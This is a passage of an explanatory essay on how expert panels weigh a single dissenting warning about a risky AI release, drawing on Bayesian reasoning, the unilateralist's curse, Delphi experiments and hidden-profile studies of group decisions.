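Part of the difference comes from the specialist's better hit rate. If she flagged only 30% of real dangers, like the others, the chance of danger would be 44%, so the silence of nine informed experts accounts for the fall from 44% to 4%. The chance also depends on who gives the warning. If one of the nine colleagues flags the case and the specialist does not, it is only 1.6%.

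Many cases fall in between. If all nine colleagues relied on the same public evaluation and would have missed the same things, their nine silences count as one, and the chance of danger is 36%. An organiser who knows only that one of ten experts raised a flag cannot tell whether the chance is 4%, 36% or 65%. To find out, the organiser needs to ask each silent expert one more question: what did you look at that would have shown you this danger if it were there?

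People already seem to give less weight to silence from someone less likely to know the answer. In the main study by Young and colleagues, 325 British adults read dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew weaker conclusions when the silent politician was a junior member with no role in finance than when it was the finance minister. A model based on likelihood ratios explained 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight conditions. The participants were lay people judging fictional politicians, but the result suggests that an organiser who states what each panellist had access to will help readers weigh the silence.

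Participants in the study treated silence as a sign of bad news when the politician would have liked to give good news but could not safely lie. Similarly, if a panellist whose employer sells the AI system leaves the question unanswered rather than calling the system safe, that silence may strengthen the lone warning. If the panellist writes "negligible", that is an explicit denial, and the reader has to judge its honesty as well as its accuracy.

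### Two experts with one source

It is harder than it sounds to check whether a second warning is independent of the first. Two independent flags from the ten experts multiply the odds that the warning is true by 15 × 15, or 225. If the second expert flags only because the first one did, the combined multiplier stays at 15. Between these extremes, the second flag multiplies the odds by the chance that she would endorse a true warning divided by the chance that she would endorse a false one. If she endorses 90% of her colleague's true warnings and 60% of the false ones, her agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

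A second expert who follows the first can still add evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that an opinion adds no weight unless it is independent. The follower may, for example, be a good judge of whom to follow. But that is evidence about the first expert's reliability, and it doesn't replace a second assessment of the danger.

A shared source also limits how much a stricter rule can reduce false alarms. Suppose half of each expert's 2% false alarm rate comes from a misleading report that all ten have read and believed. In about 1% of harmless cases, all ten then flag together, and no corroboration requirement can prevent those false alarms. Requiring three flags lowers the panel's false alarm rate to about 1%, compared with 0.09% if the experts were independent.

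Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling is often "remarkably low". In the simplest case, where every pair of experts has errors with the same correlation ρ, n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than 2. The ten experts who averaged their readings and caught 99.6% of real dangers would catch only 47% at the same false alarm rate.

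People do not reliably correct for this. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, reports that the correlation, expertise and bias of sources affected how much weight team members gave them, but sometimes not in the best way.

Usually nobody knows how correlated the experts' errors are. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result however the sources are correlated. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that strategy is to use the single best source and ignore the rest. For the panel with private information, this means listening only to the specialist. For ten equally good experts, it means picking one and ignoring the other nine, which gives up a lot of information to guard against the worst case. The result also requires the decision-maker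 to know how accurate each source is. It is useful mainly as a reason not to rely on how many experts agree. When an organiser has no idea whether the experts' errors are independent, finding out who is best placed to judge may be worth more than finding a second expert who agrees.

### The unilateralist's curse

If one person's judgment is enough, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who makes the mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, and in which all of them want what is best for everyone. If each wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile with probability p, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

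1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is the formula for the false alarm rate of the one-flag rule. In the paper's main example, the step is harmful by one standard deviation of the members' errors, so each member has a 16% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one member acts by mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. If experts each raise false alarms in 2% of cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% on a panel of ten and 64% on a panel of fifty.

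One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse applies equally when any member can block something good. If every expert on an AI panel can veto a release, the most pessimistic member decides each time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position allow for the fact that their judgment matters only when everyone else disagrees. In their model, where the errors and the true values vary by the same amount, a member of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. Where this is impractical, they suggest deferring to an institution or a majority vote while keeping one's own opinion.

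They favour majority voting partly because, like the median, it is robust to outliers. But their calculations assume that everyone has equally good information and differs only by random error, as in the case of ten experts with shared information. When one member has seen something the others could not have seen, a vote discards that information. The first remedy they propose is for members to share data and reasoning, which would help the specialist far more than a vote would. They note an exception for cases where sharing information can itself be dangerous. A panellist who has found the laboratory instruction that makes a pathogen attack feasible should not send it to eleven colleagues.

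Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly support their case for conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have told him to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, treats this concession as a serious weakness in the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissent may simply be more memorable, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. If so, the right amount of conformity depends on the organisation. A company whose staff already hesitate to raise concerns is biased against solo warnings, and requiring corroboration strengthens that bias.

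### Letting one person trigger a check

An obvious response to the unilateralist's curse is to let a single expert escalate a warning but not stop a release. Armstrong (2016) defends a similar division of labour in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, using the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on to the next stage, because many later stages of drug development are designed to find side effects. One person's early error does little harm if somebody competent will look for it.

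A numerical example supports the reply. Suppose any single flag triggers a check, and the investigator confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless cases. With shared information, the panel catches 87% of real dangers with a 0.9% false alarm rate, both slightly better than under the two-flag rule. With private information, it catches 67%, compared with 12% under the two-flag rule, and the false alarm rate is again 0.9%.

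Requiring a second expert means more than 200 checks for every 1,000 assessments at the 5% base rate. The curse remains, since a bigger panel still produces more mistaken flags, but each one now leads to an investigation instead of a cancelled release. If a miss is 26 times as bad as a false alarm, the checks are worthwhile with shared information as long as each is less than about a sixth as bad as a false alarm. With private information, each check could be more than three times as bad as a false alarm and still be worthwhile.

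The check must also be able to find the danger. If the investigator confirms only 20% of real dangers, the panel with private information catches 15%, hardly more than under the two-flag rule. Asking the other nine members whether they agree is equivalent to applying the two-flag rule. The investigator needs the specialist's access or must repeat her test. de Oliveira and colleagues find that when there are more than two possible actions, the most robust strategy divides the decision into separate comparisons and gives each to the source that is best at it. If a panel can ignore a warning, investigate it or delay the release, it might therefore be best for the specialist to decide whether to investigate and for someone else to decide whether to delay.

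Armstrong's argument is weaker when applied to AI because, as he notes, later stages catch errors only where a society has built them. A lone expert who relies on a later check that does not exist is in the same position as one nobody heard. He expects the curse to do the most damage with rare extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he named future AI as an example of all three.

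A check can also amount to an action if it delays the release. Sah and Stiglitz point out that examining something in sequence saves work but takes longer than having everyone judge it at once. If the release goes ahead during the investigation, a true warning may be confirmed too late to prevent the harm. If the release waits, one person can delay it, and on the panel of ten this will happen to 18% of harmless systems. A two-week delay may be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, but the company should count it as a drawback of each check.

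## Experiments on how Delphi panels treat outliers

In the calculations so far, each expert's answer was fixed, but Delphi panellists can revise their answers between rounds, so a lone warning can shrink before anyone averages it or counts it as a flag. In the panel of ten, the dissenter's 40% lifted the arithmetic mean above the company's 3% limit. If she sees the first-round results and moves halfway towards her colleagues' 1%, to 20.5%, the mean falls to 2.95% and the release goes ahead, even if nobody has looked at her evidence.

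Since the late 1960s, researchers have tested how readily Delphi panelists with unusual answers move towards the group, and whether this makes the group more accurate. These panelists do tend to move, and on the questions tested, this has usually removed more error than it added. However, few of those questions resemble a warning about a rare catastrophe.

### The RAND experiments of 1968

Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer about 350 factual questions in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people. Typical questions were how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to guess, and the researchers could look up the truth.

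A group usually answered 20 questions, saw the median and the upper and lower quartiles of its answers, and then answered again. First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of more than 100. After the feedback, the answers drew closer together and the medians became somewhat more accurate. Across 220 questions, the median improved on 89, worsened on 51 and stayed the same on 80. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 89 to 51 would have occurred by chance less than once in 100 times. None of the 11 groups had more medians worsen than improve.

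The students might have improved simply by thinking again, so Dalkey asked two groups for second answers without feedback. One group waited a day, and its median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. A control group that saw feedback improved on eight and worsened on five. The other group waited half an hour, and its median improved on four questions and worsened on seven. It then saw feedback and answered a third time, improving on nine and worsening on five. The differences are small, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from seeing other people's answers.

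### Why the group improved

A group can converge without its median changing, as happens when everyone moves exactly to the median. The median improves only if some members cross it in the direction of the true value, so improvement depends on which members change their estimates.

Dalkey divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer to a question, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be near the median already, and their first answers were more accurate on average than the swingers'. This difference in accuracy is enough to improve the group's mean if the swingers move towards the holdouts, even if nobody learns anything about the question. Suppose the true answer is 100, six holdouts average 90 and six swingers average 40, so the group's mean is 65. If the swingers move halfway to that mean, their average rises to 52.5 and the group's rises to about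 71.

This accounts for only part of the improvement. The number of questions on which the whole group beat its holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. If swingers had only moved towards the group's mean, the holdouts would have stayed ahead of the whole group on every question where they started ahead. Dalkey concluded that feedback had brought out knowledge that members had not used the first time, but could not explain how.

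The same arithmetic makes a group less accurate when the swinger was right to begin with. If the true risk is close to 40%, the dissenter's move to 20.5% takes the panel's mean further from the truth. Another round helps only to the extent that distance from the group is a sign of error. It usually was on the question about telephones in Africa, because all the students were guessing from shared information.

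### The "pull of the median"

Dalkey described two forces acting on each student's answer, a pull towards the group's median and a pull towards the truth. The chance that a student would change an answer rose almost linearly with the answer's distance from the median, up to about twice the distance between the median and the nearer quartile, and became erratic beyond that. The size of the change also grew with distance from the median. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, so the truth had some influence, but much less than the median.

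A correct outlier is therefore somewhat less likely to change their answer than a mistaken one, so a warning that survives a round of feedback deserves a little more weight. As an invented example, suppose that 90 of 100 outlying answers are mistaken and 10 are right, and that feedback persuades 70% of the mistaken members and 50% of the correct ones to adopt the group's view. The panel loses 63 errors and five correct answers, and the share of the remaining 32 outliers who are right rises from 10% to 16%. This is a good result for ordinary estimates, but for warnings of catastrophe it is worthwhile only if losing a correct warning is less than about 13 times as bad as keeping a mistaken one.

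Agreement also rose more than accuracy. In the first round, the average error increased in proportion to the spread of the answers, so the spread was a useful guide to the group's error. In the second round, a given spread went with a larger error than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Someone who saw only the final answers would have overestimated the group's reliability. On questions where groups were already very accurate in the first round, they tended to get worse in the second, and Dalkey suggested that it might be better to skip the second round if organisers could identify those questions in advance.

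Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, cite research on advice-taking in which people usually give their own opinion too much weight relative to others'. This is compatible with Dalkey's complaint, though the two seem to conflict. If twelve experts are equally well informed and make independent errors, each one's best estimate is the average of all twelve, so a dissenter ought to move eleven-twelfths of the way towards her colleagues' average. But the organiser will average the answers anyway. If every member moves to the average first, the result is the same but the spread is lost. If only the dissenter moves, the organiser in effect counts the majority twice. So the estimate a member should believe after seeing the results may differ from the one she should report to the organiser.

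Dalkey hoped that panel members would move less towards the median if they weren't shown it. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested this on 20 general knowledge questions by telling each member only where their answer ranked in the group. They found no improvement over the usual feedback. When they instead added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, and people also changed more of their answers.

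This suggests that when an expert has tested an AI system herself, circulating her test results would do more good than circulating her score. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment's organisers could choose facts they knew to be relevant, while a real panel has to judge whether the dissenter's test was sound.

### Panels shown an invented group answer

When someone moves towards a group's real answer, it is hard to tell whether they are conforming or making sensible use of other people's knowledge. Several researchers have tried to separate the two by showing people a false group answer.

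Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, asked 21 participants from a transport planning class to rate the importance of nine goals for a hypothetical new transport link on a nine-point scale. One goal was to keep building and operating costs low. After the first round, the researchers replaced the results for this goal with an invented distribution whose mean was very different. They chose this goal partly because the group already seemed to agree on it. A number of participants then moved their ratings towards the false mean, although they could have ignored the false figures or moved the other way to pull the average back towards their own view.

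The spread of ratings for that goal changed by the equivalent of eight of the 21 participants (38%) giving a new rating. None of the other eight goals changed as much, but one changed by 29% with genuine feedback, so the false figures may explain only part of the movement. In the next round, participants saw the real second-round results and mostly returned to their original ratings. A small effect remained, as the average rating was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth.

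The recovery suggests that people can return to their own view once the apparent majority weakens, but a dissenter on a real panel may never see that happen. Scheibe and colleagues also found that the participants who ended up closest to the most common answer were less satisfied with the process and had more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback. They warned that anonymity might encourage people to give in "only on paper" while keeping their original opinion. On a risk panel, this would remove a warning from the record while the person who gave it still believed it.

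The importance of a goal is a value judgment with no correct answer, so this experiment cannot show whether false feedback makes people less accurate. A later experiment used 30 factual statements and two groups of 30 US Air Force officers. Each group received false statistics on a different 15 statements, so the other group served as a comparison for each statement. The false statistics were highly effective at producing the result the experimenter wanted, and further rounds strengthened the effect. Officers who received them also became less confident overall, regardless of their initial confidence. A similar experiment on value judgments had much the same results.

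False group feedback can also sway people who know the subject. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then showed them false group answers. Most tended to move towards the false answer, even though they had more than enough expertise to make a reasonable estimate themselves. More rounds again made the effect stronger, but this time participants mostly became more confident as the rounds went on. If misled people can become either more or less confident, an organiser can't use final confidence to tell whether a dissenter has changed her mind for a good reason.

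The median in a real panel is genuine but can still be wrong. If eleven members have all relied on the same outdated evaluation of an AI system, their median is likely to draw the twelfth member's estimate toward it, just as an invented median would.

### Who changes their mind

The best-established predictor of whether panelists change their answers is how far they are from the group. Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975), in *Propensity to Change Responses in a Delphi Round as a Function of Dogmatism*, ran a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students in education, most of them schoolteachers. They used a questionnaire to identify the most and least dogmatic students, then compared the two groups on four kinds of question. In the second round, 51% to 76% of those outside the interquartile range changed their answers, depending on the group and the kind of question, compared with 5% to 30% of those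 inside it.

They had expected dogmatic students to change their answers less, but these students changed significantly more. They suggested that dogmatic people may look to authority for support, and that the group's median was the only authority available. In the second round, the dogmatic students did change less on subjects they knew well, such as class sizes and teachers' salaries. This gives some hope that a specialist will hold firm on her own subject, but the difference was no longer significant in the third round, and an organiser can't count on a stubborn personality to protect a warning.

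In the RAND experiments, women were also more likely than men to change their answers at any given distance from the median. Women were less accurate on average on these almanac questions, and less accurate students of both sexes changed more, but women still changed more than men of similar accuracy. The participants were American students in 1968, so the pattern may not hold today. It does show that some panel members can be more likely than others to change their answers for reasons unrelated to who is right.

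Findings are mixed on whether confidence helps a correct dissenter hold their position. In a 2011 study of people forecasting Australian rules football, members in a minority changed their forecasts more, and so did members with low confidence. Scheibe and colleagues found only sketchy evidence that confidence mattered. Confidence would help correct dissenters more than mistaken ones only if it went with accuracy. Among Dalkey's groups, the correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65, and selecting the members who rated themselves most highly never produced a more accurate subgroup.

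In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested several of these influences together. They recruited 252 people online and asked each ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level for each question. They then saw the answers and reasons of between six and 18 other people and could revise their own. The researchers had collected these answers beforehand from 30 people. Whether a participant had first answered yes or no, two-thirds of the answers they saw were the opposite.

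First-round confidence made no significant difference to whether people changed their minds. In the researchers' model, scoring ten points higher on "actively open-minded thinking", a questionnaire measure of how receptive someone is to evidence against their own view, went with about 31% higher odds of changing an answer. People changed their answers less often in groups of ten than in groups of seven, but more often again in groups of 13 to 19. Group size had no effect on "virtuous" opinion change, meaning change that makes an answer more accurate.

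The design makes conformity easy to study because everyone saw a majority against them, whether they were right or wrong. The majority was therefore no evidence of the right answer, although participants didn't know this. Organisers of risk panels would like to recruit people who listen to contrary evidence, but given the result on open-mindedness, these may be the people most likely to drop a correct warning when the others disagree. The experiment used a two-to-one majority, which is much weaker than the eleven-to-one majority against the expert with the pathogen warning, so it cannot show how she would respond.

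### Whether giving reasons protects a correct minority

The obvious remedy is to circulate the dissenter's reasons along with the numbers, as many Delphi studies do. Bolger and Wright make the theoretical case for this. In their review of social psychology research, they find that consensus strongly influences the outcome and can make it less accurate when there are valid minority opinions. A panel gains from a second round only if members far from the truth move more than members close to it, so they need a good clue to where the truth is. Bolger and Wright argue that detailed reasoning is the best clue available, provided that the panel evaluates it.

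Early tests of whether sharing reasons improves accuracy were disappointing. In one RAND experiment, students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range had to write down their reasons, which the organisers summarised for everyone before the next round. A control group received only the statistics. Dalkey found that the group given reasons was no more accurate than the control group and improved no more between rounds. In another experiment that circulated reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards, but there was no control group, so it is unclear whether the reasons were responsible.

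These results are only weak evidence against circulating a specialist's reasons. The students had no private information, so sharing their reasons was what Dalkey called "piling opinion on opinion". He expected rapidly diminishing returns from this but thought hard information might be different, and the follow-up experiment with added facts supports that view. A record of what happened when an expert tested a system is not comparable to a student's explanation of a guess about telephones.

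Bolger and colleagues also varied the reasons participants saw. Some saw one reason for each side, repeated in slightly different words, and others saw three different ones. The variety of reasons did not by itself affect how often people changed their minds, but it altered the effect of group size. Every participant saw reasons, so the experiment does not compare giving reasons with giving none. It also does not test a single strong reason against many weak ones, which is the situation that matters most for a lone warning.

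Panellists' own explanations suggest that they change their scores partly because they think further and partly because they copy others. Fish and colleagues (2020) collected 2,298 reasons that participants in three Delphi surveys gave for changing their scores. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%), followed by "vicarious thinking" (21%), or taking other people's views into account. Participants attributed 68% of the vicarious thinking to seeing others' scores, or about one in seven of all reasons. The true influence of others' scores may well be larger, because people do not always know that a majority has swayed them, and reflection is a more flattering reason to give.

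On this evidence, sharing reasons may help a correct minority, especially when the reasons contain facts that the others lack, but an organiser can't rely on it to offset panellists' tendency to move towards the median. These experiments didn't require anyone to answer the dissenter's argument, so the majority could read it and give the same number again.

### From almanac questions to rare catastrophes

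There is good evidence that Delphi works on average. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a review of experiments, compared Delphi groups with "statistical groups", whose members' separate answers are combined without discussion or feedback. Delphi groups did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. An organiser who abolished feedback to protect lone warnings would therefore lose some accuracy on everyday questions and leave mistakes like the starfish count uncorrected.

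But the same review cautions that laboratory Delphis differ from the original idea in important ways, including the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive. As Dalkey and Brown acknowledged, most of RAND's experiments used almanac questions, while in practice people use Delphi when nobody can look up the answer. Brockhoff (1975), in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, pointed out that researchers had judged groups' forecasting ability by their performance on such questions, though it was unclear how similar the two tasks were. One RAND result illustrates how they can differ, since students did best with about 30 seconds per question and worse with one or two minutes. Nobody would assess a pathogen risk in 30 seconds, and Dalkey warned against applying the figure to more complex judgments.

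The experiments are also small for the questions they address. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a conventional comparison of Delphi groups of five and nine would need 840 people to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect. The two earlier studies of group size that they found had no more than seven groups of each size. In one, larger groups were slightly less accurate but more confident.

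A more basic problem is that most of the RAND results concern the group's median, which one person can hardly move. If a single student in each group had been right and had switched to the group's view every time, the medians would have been almost the same. A 64% rate of improvement is therefore compatible with losing nearly every correct lone answer. To measure that loss, researchers would have to find the people whose first-round answers were far from the group's but close to the truth, and count how many kept those answers. Dalkey came closest to this when he compared students at different distances from the median and from the truth, but some combinations had too few cases for a reliable estimate.

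None of the questions dealt with a rare catastrophe, and none was designed to give one member private information. The experiments are strong evidence that outliers move towards the group and fair evidence that this helps correct ordinary errors. If one member has seen something the others have not, the experiments show only that she would feel a pull towards the group, not how often she would resist it.

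### Dropout and definitions of consensus

A panel can also appear to converge because dissenters leave. They may be the most likely to leave, since they have to keep defending their answers. Laboratory experiments are a poor test of this because paid students who answer within a few hours have little reason to quit, while experts on a real panel may have to answer the same questions over several months.

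Suppose 28 of 40 panellists (70%) rate a risk as low, and the threshold for consensus is 75%. If four of the 28 and six of the other 12 drop out before the next round, and nobody changes their mind, 24 of the remaining 30 (80%) rate the risk as low and the panel can report a consensus. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of the people who left with those of the people who stayed. The overall dropout rate, here 25%, would not reveal it.

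How a study defines consensus also affects whether anyone notices a lost warning. In all three surveys that Fish and colleagues examined, more items met the criteria for consensus in the second round than in the first. Organisers hope for this increase, but it is not separate evidence that the panel is right, because some of it may come from panellists being drawn towards the median.

The definitions of consensus that Delphi studies use give little weight to a single dissenter. With a 75% agreement threshold, a panel of twelve can reach consensus even if three members object. Another common rule limits the interquartile range, for example to two units on a ten-unit scale, as Scheibe and colleagues describe. If eleven members answer 1 and the twelfth answers 9, the interquartile range is zero, the same as if all twelve had agreed.

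Scheibe and colleagues objected to such rules because they can miss important disagreements, including a panel split into two camps. They argued that since Delphi naturally pushes opinions together, any disagreement that survives deserves special interest. They proposed stopping when answers are stable instead of when panellists agree. To measure stability, the organiser counts how many people gave each rating in two successive rounds, adds up the sizes of the differences, halves the total and divides by the number of panellists. Even participants who had already given the most common rating changed their answers about 15% of the time, so the researchers treated anything below 15% as noise and the panel as stable.

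This is an improvement for large minorities, because a lasting split can now count as a finding instead of a failure to agree. It does much less for a lone warning. If the twelfth expert gives up and changes her rating from 9 to 1 while everyone else stays put, only one rating in twelve has changed, or 8%. The panel counts as stable under this rule, so the organiser can stop even though the only warning has just disappeared.

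## Experiments on whether one correct member can persuade a group

In most Delphi studies, a dissenter can at best send her colleagues a written summary of her reasons, whereas in a meeting she can argue with them. Experiments on group discussion suggest that her chances of persuading them depend mainly on whether she can prove her answer on the spot. One member who has solved a puzzle with a provable answer usually persuades everyone else, but on questions of judgment the group usually goes with the view most members held before the discussion.

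The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called these two kinds of problem "intellective" and "judgmental". He described the usual outcome on intellective problems as "truth wins", meaning that one correct member is enough to persuade the group. Under a stricter pattern, "truth-supported wins", two members must be correct, so the group in effect applies an unwritten corroboration requirement.

### When truth wins

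In a typical puzzle, Paul looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly answer that there isn't enough information.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this puzzle to Swiss students. Working alone, 22% solved it, and after discussion in groups of three to five, 63% gave the right answer. All 11 groups that contained a solver reached the right answer, including five in which the solver faced a unanimous majority. In four of the 11, someone else was more confident than the solver. The researchers excluded one other group that had a solver but answered wrongly, because it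 argued that widowers might count as neither married nor unmarried.

A written argument can work too, though less reliably. In another of their experiments, students read a fellow student's argument against their own answer to a short maths problem. Those who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 45% of cases, and nobody who had been right switched to the wrong one. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that an argument setting out every step of the Linda puzzle persuaded about 50% of those who had started with the wrong answer, while one that left steps out persuaded 22%.

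Claidière and his co-authors also tested groups averaging 19 students. In groups that could talk, the correct answer spread from as few as two students to a whole group of 14. In other groups, students could look at their neighbours' answers but not discuss them, and accuracy rose no faster than when they had worked alone. A Delphi round that circulates only scores is closer to the groups without discussion.

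In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what a correct member needs to persuade a group. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the correct member must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Correct members persuade their groups less often when any of these conditions is missing. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children say €10 because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like a loss. Only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member got it right, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. The researchers suggest that a child who can do the sum may still be unable to explain why €10 is wrong.

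Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, found a lower success rate among adults. They asked Argentine students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group reached the right answer 27% of the time for arguments about everyday facts, and in 7 of 17 cases for arguments about abortion. With only two possible answers, some of these lone members had probably guessed, so they couldn't have shown the others why their answer was right. Still, most of the failures on everyday facts came from an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. An expert who tells a panel that its reassuring conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence faces a similar problem.

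### The Auckland experiment

Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, tested how people answer questions that invite a confident mistake when they can see one another's answers but cannot discuss them. In the experiment, 52 students answered each of five questions ten times. Between rounds, students saw how many of the people they were connected to had chosen each option. They earned ten tokens for a right answer, none for a wrong one and six for "I am not sure", which gave them an incentive to admit ignorance.

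The researchers called a question "tricky" if many students got it wrong in the first round instead of saying they were unsure. The trickiest was a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For another question, students had to say whether a picture had more black or white dots, but the researchers had adjusted it so that nobody could tell by looking. They gave one group member the answer and told everyone they had done so.

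| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card puzzle | 25% | 46% | 29% | 27% |
| Dots | 25% | 16% | 59% | 82% |

The same share of students started with the right answer on both questions, but the shares who ended with it were very different. On the dots question, most students knew they didn't have the answer, so they were free to follow someone who might. On the card puzzle, nearly half were already committed to a wrong answer. Across all five questions, about half of those who began unsure ended up right, compared with about a quarter of those who began wrong.

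The dots question is unusually close to a lone warning because one person had private information and the others knew that someone did. The result is encouraging, but it was partly due to luck, since right guesses outnumbered wrong ones in the first round. The experiment also had no control group without feedback.

Discussion seems to make a large difference to the card puzzle. Massolo and Traversi cite earlier experiments in which about 9% of people solved it alone and 75% solved it in groups that could talk. The format differed from Auckland's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a group facing a tricky question should discuss it rather than give another round of scores.

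### Hidden profiles

In these puzzles, the solver has everything needed to prove the answer, but each member of a risk panel may hold only part of the evidence. When a group can reach the right answer only by combining its members' parts, psychologists call the situation a hidden profile. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president.

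The researchers wrote a full profile of each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each, along with some neutral facts. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, the researchers divided A's good points so that each member read a different two, while everyone read all of A's bad points. In one version, they also divided B's bad points among the members, while everyone read all of B's good points.

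| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |

Each member therefore had reason to prefer B, although the group as a whole had all the facts that favoured A. Members recorded a private preference, handed back the profiles and then discussed the choice until they agreed. The experimenters warned them that their colleagues might have read different facts.

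A was chosen by 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but by only 18% of the groups whose facts were divided among members. Discussion mostly reinforced the first impression, as members afterward remembered more of the winning option's good points and hardly any more of its bad ones.

Probability explains part of this. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one member of a group of four has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). On a panel of twelve, the chance for the shared fact rises to 99%, while the chance for the private one stays at 30%. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already favour, which makes a private fact against the majority's choice even less likely to come up.

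In the 25 groups where three members began with one preference and the fourth with another, the fourth member's candidate never won. Some of these lone members preferred a worse candidate, so their defeat did not hurt the group's decision. But all seven groups that chose A even though the facts were divided among members began with at least two people who already supported A. This looks like "truth-supported wins", though seven groups is a small sample.

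Later studies have repeatedly confirmed this result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts, as reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of that time on shared facts. Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) asked teams of three physicians to diagnose hypothetical patients. The teams were more likely to bring up facts they all knew than other facts, and brought them up earlier.

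### How dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make groups share more facts. They tested this by dividing the facts so that two members would favour B and two would favour C, but these groups chose A no more often.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) ran a better test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job, again with the facts divided among the members. The researchers first asked each student which candidate they preferred, then formed groups with different patterns of disagreement.

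| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 100% (19 of 19) |

Disagreement led groups to discuss the facts more thoroughly. Groups with any dissent talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups without it, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. Even a mistaken warning may therefore improve a panel's decision if it makes the other members share what they know.

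The evidence for this is modest. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, groups in which one member disagreed with the other two found the best candidate only 5% of the time. The 62% figure is weak for a different reason. The researchers couldn't randomly choose who would favour the best candidate despite being given misleading facts, and students who did so may have been more perceptive or more persuasive than the rest.

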